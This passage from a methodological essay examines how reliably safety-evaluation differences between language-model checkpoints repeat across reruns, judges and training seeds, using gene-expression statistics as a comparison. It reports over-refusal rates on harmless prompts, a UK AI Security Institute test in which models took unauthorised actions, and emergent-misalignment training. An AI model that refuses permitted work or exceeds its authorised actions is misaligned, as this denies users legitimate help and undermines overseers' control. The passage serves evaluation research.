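Two seeds per recipe are worse, since the variance of t is then infinite. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which compares ways of training a model to refuse unsafe requests, had two seeds for each of three recipes. It instead uses the simpler check of whether a recipe's effect is much larger than the gaps between seeds. The largest gap at any matched stage of training was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points for wrongly refusing harmless ones. The main effects were far larger, but the paper advises against treating small differences as stable.

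### Rare behaviours

The rankings by difference and by p-value match closely only for behaviours with mid-range rates. Many of the behaviours that matter most for safety are rare, and for them the rankings by difference, fold change and p-value can disagree sharply. In the following example, each checkpoint gives 500 independent answers for each behaviour.

| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
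|---|---|---|
| Occurrences, checkpoint A | 1 | 200 |
| Occurrences, checkpoint B | 4 | 250 |
| Difference | 0.6 points | 10 points |
| Fold change | 4 | 1.25 |
| 95% range for the fold change | 0.45 to 36 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| p-value | 0.37 | 0.0015 |

The ranges come from an approximate formula for the standard error of the natural logarithm of the fold change, where x_A and x_B are the numbers of occurrences:

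standard error ≈ √((1 − p_A)/x_A + (1 − p_B)/x_B)

For the rare behaviour, the standard error of the log fold change is 1.12. Multiplying by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a 95% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about nine in either direction. For the common behaviour, the standard error is 0.07 and the interval extends about 15% either way. Precision depends much more on the number of occurrences than on the number of trials. To measure the rare behaviour's fold change as precisely as the common one's, an evaluator would need about 125,000 answers from each checkpoint.

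Even if the rare behaviour's true rates were 0.2% and 0.8%, about one repeat of the test in eight would show no increase. In more than a third of repeats, checkpoint A would have no occurrences, so the fold change would be undefined. If the behaviour had not changed and both checkpoints had a true rate of 0.4%, their observed rates would still differ at least fourfold in about three repeats out of ten, counting repeats where only one checkpoint has no occurrences. Ranking by fold change would put these chance differences above the common behaviour's well-supported rise from 40% to 50%.

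Fold change did better in the MAQC data because microarray noise was roughly proportional to the reading, so most genes' fold changes were about equally precise. RNA sequencing counts fragments, so weakly active genes, which yield few fragments, pose the same difficulty as rare behaviours in checkpoint comparisons. Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, split data from two strains of mice into halves and ranked the genes in each half by fold change between the strains. Only 21 of the top 100 genes in one half were in the top 100 of the other, and weakly active genes tended to show the largest changes. When Love and colleagues pulled poorly supported fold changes towards zero, the overlap rose to 81.

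A ranking by difference has the opposite fault, because it would put a rise from 0.2% to 0.8% below a rise from 40% to 41%. Yet over a million conversations, the rare behaviour would go from 2,000 occurrences to 8,000. Counting safe answers instead of harmful ones also hides the change, since 499 safe answers out of 500 look much like 496.

Some behaviours are too rare for either measure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a behaviour that never appears in testing can still occur after release, because users send more requests, and more varied ones, than testers do. An evaluator who sees no occurrences in 500 trials can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Microsoft's Phi-4 responded harmfully to 1.0% of the requests when it answered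 each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% with one answer per request, but reached 74% and 64% with 10,000.

Developers with enough data do use fold change for rare behaviours. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and expressed the rates per 100,000 turns of conversation. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. To keep ratios finite when a count is zero, they added a half to the number of occurrences and one to the number of trials. In the example above, this would reduce the fourfold change to threefold, and counts of 0 and 4 would give a ninefold change.

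### Few behaviours and similar checkpoints

MAQC compared 12,091 genes, but a safety evaluation may cover only 20 behaviours, so overlap between short lists is much less informative. Two random lists of five behaviours out of 20 would share 25% of their entries on average, or 12.5% if the directions also had to match. For lists of 100 genes out of 12,091, the overlap with matching directions would be 0.4% by chance. Agreement in rank order is a better measure for such a small set of behaviours. Testing fewer behaviours does reduce false positives. If nothing has changed, 20 tests at the usual threshold produce one false positive on average, compared with about 600 for the genes.

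An evaluator could get closer to the scale of a gene study by ranking individual prompts. Chang and colleagues had 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. But with 20 answers per prompt, each prompt's rate can take only 21 values and has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so many prompts would tie or nearly tie in the ranking.

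The other limit is the size of the true differences. Samples A and B came from very different tissues, whereas a developer often compares a model with its immediate successor, which is closer to comparing the mixtures C and D. When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with its predecessor, nine of the 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. For six of those nine, assuming no change predicted the new rate better than their simulation did.

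When behaviours occur at middling rates and each checkpoint gets 500 independent trials, the difference in rate between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 10 points across behaviours, the reliability of the measured differences is about 0.91, and two laboratories would put a pair of behaviours in the same order about 86% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the reliability falls to 0.29 and the order agreement to 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ranking behaviours by p-value instead of by difference would not help, because at these rates the two rankings are nearly the same.

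Even the direction of a small difference can depend on which checkpoint a researcher saves. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models learn better if they first train on artificial sequences of brackets. It compared 12 pairs of models at a single checkpoint, after 10,000 training steps, and then averaged the differences over checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000. Averaging reversed the sign of the difference in six of the 12 pairs on a grammar benchmark, but in none on a broader set of tasks. In one of the pairs that reversed, a gain of 2.93 points at the single checkpoint became an average loss of 0.28 points, and only two of the six checkpoints in the average showed any gain.

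## How well differences repeat when the same checkpoints are tested again

When an evaluator tests the same checkpoint twice, the weights have not changed, so any change in the result comes from the measurement. The model may give a different answer, the judge may label the same answer differently, or the hardware may round its sums differently.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often individual refusals change. Four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion weights, answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The seeds fix the randomness of the answers, not of training. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received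 more than one label.

That figure grows with the number of answers, so it is not an error rate. If each answer had a 2% chance of an unusual label, about a third of prompts would get at least one unusual label across 20 answers. Larsen found that single answers from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label over all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Instability, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, was also concentrated in certain topics. It affected 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average share of prompts that changed label from 24.9% to 11.4%.

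Average refusal rates are much steadier. At a temperature of 1, 23.6% of Llama's prompts changed label at least once over five seeds. But a prompt's most common label covered 92.6% of its answers on average, so the prediction noise, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), can be no more than about 0.074. Over 876 prompts, that gives the refusal rate a standard error from sampling of at most

√(0.074 / 876) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

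Almost a quarter of the prompts can therefore change label while the refusal rate moves by about one percentage point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can move the average much more. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but because most answers were refusals, they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

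In most of the disagreements, the Llama judge labelled an answer as a refusal and Haiku did not. This happened 2,520 times, while the reverse happened 203 times. The overall refusal rate was therefore 87% with the Llama judge and 80% with Haiku.

The measured difference between the two checkpoints also depended on the judge. With Haiku as judge, the refusal rates were 81.3% for Qwen and 79.3% for Llama, a difference of 2 points. With the Llama judge, Larsen's counts imply rates of about 91% and 83%, a difference of nearly 8 points. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is more accurate.

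A judge can also label identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, and Haiku, the judge, gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. It gave mixed labels to only one of Llama's 643 sets of identical answers. Haiku ran at its default temperature, which probably added to the inconsistency.

### Reruns at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero can give different answers to the same prompt, although in principle it should give the same one every time. Graphics processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other requests the processor is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In Larsen's experiment, Llama gave five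 identical answers to 73.4% of prompts at temperature zero, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affect a safety result. They disguised requests by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, then sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Their main measure, the harm gap, is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, so it is zero for a model that refuses everything.

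When Zhang and colleagues repeated a supposedly deterministic run, only 12–58% of the answers were identical, and 1.0–4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. If 4.3% of verdicts flipped and every flip moved the harm gap in the same direction, the gap would change by 8.6 points. Over four to eight repetitions per model, it actually changed by 1 to 6 points. They caution that flips may not cancel each other out as well under other conditions.

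They also published results from three separate runs of the same four checkpoints on the disguised requests, so readers can compare the rankings.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (three runs) | Harm gap in points (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99%, 99%, 98% | 0, 0, −1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91%, 92%, 88% | 61, 59, 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93%, 93%, 93% | 45, 42, 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 91%, 91%, 91% | 28, 25, 27 |

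The harm gap ranked the models in the same order in every run, but the refusal rate for harmful requests did not. On refusal rate, Qwen and Mistral tied in the first run, Qwen led by one point in the second, and Mistral led by three in the third. Both measures moved by a few points between runs, but models next to each other in the ranking differed by at least 12 points on the harm gap and often by only one or two on the refusal rate. Fold-change rankings in the MAQC data likewise repeated better when comparing samples A and B than when comparing the mixtures C and D.

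### Comparing two checkpoints item by item

If two checkpoints answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of McNemar's 1947 test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate.

In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,282 benchmark questions twice with the same weights, but the second run used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for some intermediate results. The calculation would be the same for two different checkpoints.

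| | Right with 8-bit numbers | Wrong with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right with 16-bit numbers | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Wrong with 16-bit numbers | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The difference in accuracy depends only on b, the number of questions that only the first version got right, and c, the number that only the second got right. The 9,487 questions that both got right and the 13,512 that both got wrong do not affect it. Here b is 1,241 and c is 1,042, so the second version got 199 fewer of the 25,282 questions right, a drop of 0.79 percentage points.

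If the two versions were equally accurate, each question on which they disagreed would be as likely to favour one as the other. The count b would then behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has an average of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The z-statistic is the distance of b from that average, in standard deviations:

z = (b − (b + c)/2) / (√(b + c)/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

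In this example, z is 199/√2,283, or 4.2, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.00003. If an evaluator treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points instead of 0.19, z would be 1.8, and the p-value would be 0.07. The evaluator could then mistake a real loss of accuracy for chance variation.

Kübler and colleagues also repeated the original run with nothing changed. In the repeat, 163 questions went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, so z was −0.3. Changing the hardware or software used to run the model flipped 2.4–2.8% of the results but changed accuracy by no more than 0.14 points.

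Many results can flip with little change in accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues tested another 8-bit version of the model, 8.7% of the results flipped, almost as many as the 9.0% in the worked example. But 1,095 flips went one way and 1,106 the other, so accuracy was practically unchanged.

For small counts, the evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Zhang and colleagues compared an early and a final stage of Tülu 3's safety and instruction training on the 100 disguised harmful requests. Refusals fell from 99 to 94, and all five disagreements went in the same direction. The chance of five coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, which gives a p-value of 0.06. A sixth disagreement in that direction would have lowered it to 0.03. Since one to four verdicts in every 100 flip between supposedly identical runs, a rerun could easily bring the p-value below 0.05.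 The harm gap rose by 26 points between the same two checkpoints, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 38, so a few flipped verdicts would not hide that change.

### Ranking benchmarks by difference or by p-value

Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama with weights compressed to 4 bits. The table shows the three benchmarks where its accuracy fell most, with z calculated from their counts.

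| Benchmark | Questions | Fall in accuracy | Right only before compression | Right only after compression | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hard questions) | 5,000 | 4.0 points | 573 | 371 | 6.6 |
| IFEval | 541 | 3.9 points | 50 | 29 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.5 points | 712 | 532 | 5.1 |

IFEval ranks second by difference and MMLU-Pro third, but they swap places when ranked by p-value, mainly because MMLU-Pro has 22 times as many questions. A second laboratory using the same benchmarks would have the same question counts, so its p-value ranking would favour MMLU-Pro for the same reason. The p-value ranking could therefore be quite repeatable even though it partly reflects benchmark size.

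The noise estimate is much more precise here than it was for the MAQC genes. It depends on √(b + c), and with 944 disagreements on MATH, a new set of questions would typically change this value by less than 2%. With only five disagreements, as in the Tülu comparison, it would typically change by about 22%, close to the 25% error in a gene's standard deviation with five readings per group. A safety evaluation made up of many small tests could therefore have unstable p-value rankings, even though every outcome is a yes or no.

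### What reruns can and cannot add

Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 50 items, with 30 favouring the first and 20 the second. Then z is 10/√50, or 1.4, and the p-value is 0.16. If the evaluator runs the test ten times, gets the same results each time and counts every run as a new set of items, the totals become 300 and 200. This raises z to 4.5 and lowers the p-value to 0.000008, but the repeats add no evidence about how the checkpoints would compare on other items.

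Real answers vary between runs, so reruns do add some information. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. With N problems and R runs, a model's average score has

variance = (data noise + prediction noise / R) / N

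More runs reduce only the prediction noise, which comes from variation between attempts at the same problem. For the median model, prediction noise was 0.34 times the data noise. Compared with one run, five runs would narrow its confidence interval by about 11%, and unlimited runs would narrow it by 14%. Running 34% more problems once each would give the same precision as unlimited reruns of the original set. The most that unlimited runs could narrow the interval for any model was 23%.

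The gain was small because, on average, models passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Higher temperatures or more problems of medium difficulty would make reruns more useful. Larsen's figures for Llama at a temperature of 1 suggest that unlimited reruns could narrow the interval for its refusal rate by at most about a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated what happens when an evaluator treats all 495 attempts (99 problems, five times each) as independent. The resulting confidence interval is only about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind. For estimating performance on those 99 problems alone, it is about twice as wide as necessary, because lasting differences in difficulty between problems are counted as random noise. With intervals calculated correctly for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring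 models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

Rerunning matters more when a test is short. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on several mathematics tests, including AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. One question is worth 3.3 points, and a single checkpoint's score varied by as much as 15 points between runs. Earlier papers had reported that several training methods improved a small DeepSeek model, but the improved scores fell within the range the original model reached by chance. The same model's scores also differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, although some of that difference may be sampling noise.

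One recommendation is to average at least ten runs on tests as short as AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can differ on this test.

Counting several events from one run as separate evidence creates the same problem as counting reruns as new items. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times across seven models. The models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, or 8%. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (Constellation Research) attributes 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. An agent that has taken one such action may well take another in the same run, so the 17 actions are not independent results. The other two actions came from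 one or two runs, so Mythos 5 accounts for eight or nine of the 10. Its rate is that number divided by the number of runs it had, rather than by all 122.

### A result that depended on the prompt format

Changing the prompts is a harder test of a result than rerunning them. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions from a public benchmark by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers took this as evidence that language models do not reason properly.

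Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models, all open and fairly small by current standards. Their analysis treated the 50 variants of a question as related rather than independent. The difference in accuracy was significant for eight models, but only for Microsoft's phi-2 after they corrected for testing 20 models.

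The other 12 models may also have been affected, even though their results were not significant. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The models' results are not independent, because they all answered the same questions, but they do suggest that the effect was more widespread than the count of eight implies.

Długosz and colleagues then tried the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two showed worked examples in reworded English, one simple and one with fixed headings, and two asked for a Python program. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of these formats.

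The estimates changed too. The table gives accuracy on the variants minus accuracy on the original questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Original format | Simple English | Structured English | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
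| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |

The average fall was 9.2 points with the original format, 4.0 and 3.2 with the English formats, and 1.3 with structured code. With simple code, the average change was a gain of 0.4 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because Długosz and colleagues selected these eight models for having significant changes. But the results for Meta-Llama-3-8B range from a fall of 7.6 points to a gain of 7.1. Judging by the p-values, each of those two estimates has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, although this is the most extreme case in the table.

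Ranking the models by difference would not have given a stable list either. Phi-2's accuracy fell the most with the original format and the second most with simple English, but it rose with simple code.

The formats probably measure somewhat different abilities. The variants contain larger numbers than the original questions, but Python does the arithmetic in the code formats, so a model that struggles with large numbers is at less of a disadvantage there. Meta-Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions also fell from 55% to 21% with simple English, where it often gave no answer. Switching formats is therefore more like switching to another brand of microarray than repeating an assay.

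Results with the original format can be compared with those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, although the model versions may have differed. The comparison published by Długosz and colleagues lists the same accuracy on the variants for both models in each of five related pairs, which looks like a copying error. For eight of the other ten models, the two studies' estimates of the change in accuracy were within 4 points of each other. They differed most on phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 11.6 points in the first study and 20.3 in the second.

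## How well differences repeat when the models are trained again

Repeating a comparison with newly trained models adds differences between training runs to the noise already present in a rerun. Chang and colleagues measured both for refusals. They used six models (three pretraining runs, two post-training seeds each) for each of the 25 recipes from Magnusson and colleagues. All 150 models answered the same 3,212 harmful prompts. Each model has about 1 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models.

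The 25 recipes differ only in their pretraining text, so comparing two of them is more like comparing the MAQC mixtures C and D than samples A and B.

### Ranking recipes by refusal rate

Chang and colleagues split the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates by source. Each figure below excludes the noise from the rows beneath it.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
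| Recipe | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 points |
| Sampled answers | 0.15 points |

With more than 64,000 answers per model, sampling noise alone would give the difference between two models a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The actual standard deviation is nearly 5 points when the two models are pretrained separately with the same recipe. A p-value calculated from the answers would therefore usually be extremely small for two such models, even though they share a recipe.

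As an estimate of its recipe's average, one model's rate has an error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the spread between recipes. So

reliability = 3.5² / (3.5² + 3.44²) = 0.51

The order-agreement formula given earlier for gene rankings implies that a developer who trained one model per recipe would put about 25% of recipe pairs in the wrong order. Two developers who each trained one model per recipe would order about a third of the pairs differently.

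For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, Chang and colleagues compared one model from each recipe in all 36 combinations and checked whether each result matched the order of the two six-model averages. The order was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons (95% interval 17.6% to 29.3%). Most reversals came from pairs with close averages. The rate was 45% when the averages were less than one point apart, but only 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

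The match between 25% and 23.4% is partly luck, because the formula refers to the true order and the six-model averages are only estimates of it. They have errors of their own, about 1.8 points, which makes disagreement more likely. But each average also includes the model under test, which makes disagreement less likely. Allowing for both, the correlation between one model's rate and the six-model average is

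√((3.5² + 1.79²) / (3.5² + 3.44²)) = 0.80

which predicts 20% wrong orders. The same calculation works for two other sets of results from the study, one using a second judge and one using harmless prompts that a model ought to answer.

| | Spread between recipes | Error of one model | Reliability | Opposite to six-model averages, observed | Opposite to six-model averages, predicted | Opposite to true order, predicted |
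|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 3.5 points | 3.44 points | 0.51 | 23.4% | 20% | 25% |
| Harmful prompts, second judge | 1.7 points | 3.02 points | 0.24 | 26.5% | 27% | 34% |
| Harmless prompts | 1.6 points | 4.51 points | 0.11 | 28.3% | 29% | 39% |

The observed figures therefore overstate how dependable single models are. For harmless prompts, comparing one model per recipe would give the wrong order almost four times in ten, which is not much better than chance.

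A single recipe also accounts for much of the spread on harmful prompts. It keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rates as most educational, and its models had an average non-refusal rate of 66.4%, compared with 57.6% for the next highest recipe. Among the other 24 recipes, the published averages imply a true spread of only about 2.1 points, and the formula predicts that about 32% of orders will be wrong. This recipe probably explains why the observed share of wrong orders, 23.4%, is higher than the predicted 20%, since it increases the standard deviation without making the other recipes easier to tell apart.

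Training three base models per recipe, with one post-training seed each, reduces the error to 1.99 points. Across all 25 recipes, reliability rises to 0.76 and the predicted share of wrong orders falls to about 16%.

### Ranking prompts

The recipe has the largest estimated effect on how often a model fails to refuse, but little effect on which prompts it fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues measured this by correlating the non-refusal rates of pairs of models across the prompts. With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise lowers these correlations. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities, which they estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. For one typical pair of models with the same base, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

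| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation across prompts | Shared entries on lists of rarely refused prompts | Leads of 10–20 points reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 75% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.779 | 59% | 26.6% |

Each list in the third column contains the prompts that a model answered rather than refused at least 90% of the time. Each list includes about 22% of all prompts, so two unrelated lists would share about 22% of their entries.

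Most of the disagreement came from prompts near the cutoff. Between models with the same base, a prompt had a rate of at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other in only one of about 240,000 comparisons. Between pretraining runs of the same recipe, this happened in about two of every thousand comparisons. Chang and colleagues also found that, on the tenth of prompts that one model refused least, a model from another pretraining run had an average non-refusal rate 93% as high as the first model's. As with the MAQC lists ranked by p-value, the entries changed from one list to another even though most of them were sound.

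The last column of the table covers groups of related prompts. When one group's non-refusal rate was 10–20 points higher than another's on one model, the order was nearly always the same on a second model with the same base, but it reversed a quarter of the time on a model from a new pretraining run. Even differences of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new pretraining run, compared with 0.05% after a new post-training seed. The group with the highest rate was the same in 67% of model pairs with the same base and 27% of model pairs from different pretraining runs. Each group has only 5 to 24 prompts, so a few prompts can change its rate considerably.

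Chang and colleagues originally planned to sort the leads by their average over six models. Leads of 2–5 points sorted that way reversed between pretraining runs 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The six models included the two being compared, and a small average lead often means that the lead has opposite signs in those two. When the researchers sorted by the lead on one model instead, leads of 2–5 points reversed 43.4% of the time.

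All these rankings describe the prompts within one model, whereas the MAQC laboratories ranked genes by the difference between two samples. The equivalent here would be to rank prompts by how much their non-refusal rates differ between two recipes. Chang and colleagues did not do this, but their correlations allow a rough estimate of how well such a ranking would repeat. If the rates vary equally across prompts in every model, that variance divides into four parts:

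- 77.9% is common to all models
- 3.2% comes from the recipe (0.811 − 0.779)
- 17.3% comes from the pretraining run (0.984 − 0.811)
- 1.6% comes from the post-training seed (1 − 0.984)

Subtracting one model's rates from another's removes the part they share. The recipe accounts for only 3.2 of the remaining 22.1 percentage points, so the measured differences have a reliability of about 0.14, even without sampling noise. If two evaluators each trained a new model with each recipe, they would put a pair of prompts in the same order about 55% of the time. If they shared the base models and repeated only the post-training, the reliability would be 0.93 and they would agree 88% of the time.

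A change that affects refusals more directly gives a more repeatable ranking. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the post-training data with ones from other public sources. By the same kind of calculation, the differences between models trained on the two sets have a reliability of about 0.6, which corresponds to an order agreement of about 70%. Much of the difference came from one source of prompts, whose training examples were part of the original safety data.

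These estimates don't show whether a list ranked by difference would repeat better than one ranked by p-value. Neither Chang and colleagues nor the other researchers who have measured training noise in language models appear to have compared the two. Chang and colleagues have released the judge's labels for every model and prompt, so others could make the comparison without training new models.

### Reusing a seed

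Reusing a training seed does not reproduce a model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and the data in the same order. The runs still differed through the randomness of the graphics processors, and the two new runs used different hardware and software from the original. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average across the prompts. That is much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that share a base.

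Whether a difference repeats matters for experiments that train one model per condition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They trained eight models once on each of 13 datasets, using a single seed, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They argue that training randomness cannot explain a difference between a model and its control because both used the same seed.

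A shared seed gives both models the same starting point, but their training can still diverge in ways that have nothing to do with harmful answers. The reruns by Chang and colleagues show how much this can happen in pretraining, though models probably diverge less in one short round of further training from a common base.

Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. This claim is about particular checkpoints, so it doesn't require training with more seeds. But to attribute a pattern of misbehaviour to a dataset, they would need to train on that dataset again and see whether the pattern returned.

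### When small experiments order recipes correctly

Developers often test recipes on small models before training a large one, so they need the small models to rank the recipes correctly. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained 1,050 models to study this, with 14 model sizes and three seeds for every recipe. They ranked the recipes by the average score of models with 150 million weights on ten question-answering benchmarks, and about 80% of pairs of recipes were in the same order as for models with 1 billion weights. By the order-agreement formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.81 between the two sets of scores. Some of the errors came from noise, and others may have come from recipes that work better at one size than another.

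Results varied greatly between benchmarks. Tiny models' scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ordered the recipes fairly well. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ordered them barely better than chance until the models were almost as large and fully trained as the final ones. Magnusson and colleagues explain this by comparing the spread between recipes with the noise between seeds. Some benchmarks order recipes well because scores hardly change between seeds, and others because the recipes' scores are far apart.

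The reliability formula gives the same explanation. If the true spread between recipes is k times the noise, then

reliability = k² / (1 + k²)

How well a benchmark orders recipes depends only on the ratio of its spread to its noise. A benchmark with a spread of 1 point and noise of 0.5 points does as well as one with a spread of 10 points and noise of 5. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, this ratio, k, was about 1 for refusals of harmful prompts.

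Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this idea with the models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. They divided both by the average score. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked the recipes correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with it.

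Developers can measure variation between the last checkpoints of a single run without any extra training. To see whether it can stand in for variation between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different initial weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoint variation can therefore show which benchmarks vary more between runs, but not necessarily by how much. The benchmarks tested knowledge and skill in models without safety training, so refusals might behave differently.

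Changing how a benchmark is scored can improve the ratio. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved so few problems that their accuracy ranked the recipes little better than chance. When Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, those probabilities predicted the order of the large models' accuracy about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

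### Training noise and sampling noise

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of questions or the choice of training seed adds more noise. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On the benchmarks they used, the standard deviation between seeds was generally well below the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions.

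That comparison makes the seeds look less important than they are, however, because a 95% margin is about twice a standard error. The seed noise in their results ranged from about 0.4 times the sampling standard error on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to about 1.6 times on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The ratio depends partly on test length, since longer tests have smaller standard errors.

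In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found more training noise when they trained existing models to reason in Greek. They trained a 36-billion-weight Qwen model three times on the same data, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. They put the sampling margin of error at 3.4 points and describe the training noise as about twice as large. If 3.4 points is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times that.

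With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Most of the observed spread came from the second run, in which the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

In the refusal tests by Chang and colleagues, training noise was even larger relative to sampling noise. For their main recipe, the error from training a single model was 3.44 points. The standard error from the choice of 3,212 prompts would be about 0.6 points if the prompts were independent, based on the variation between them. Many prompts are related, so the true sampling error is larger.

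### Large effects and small effects

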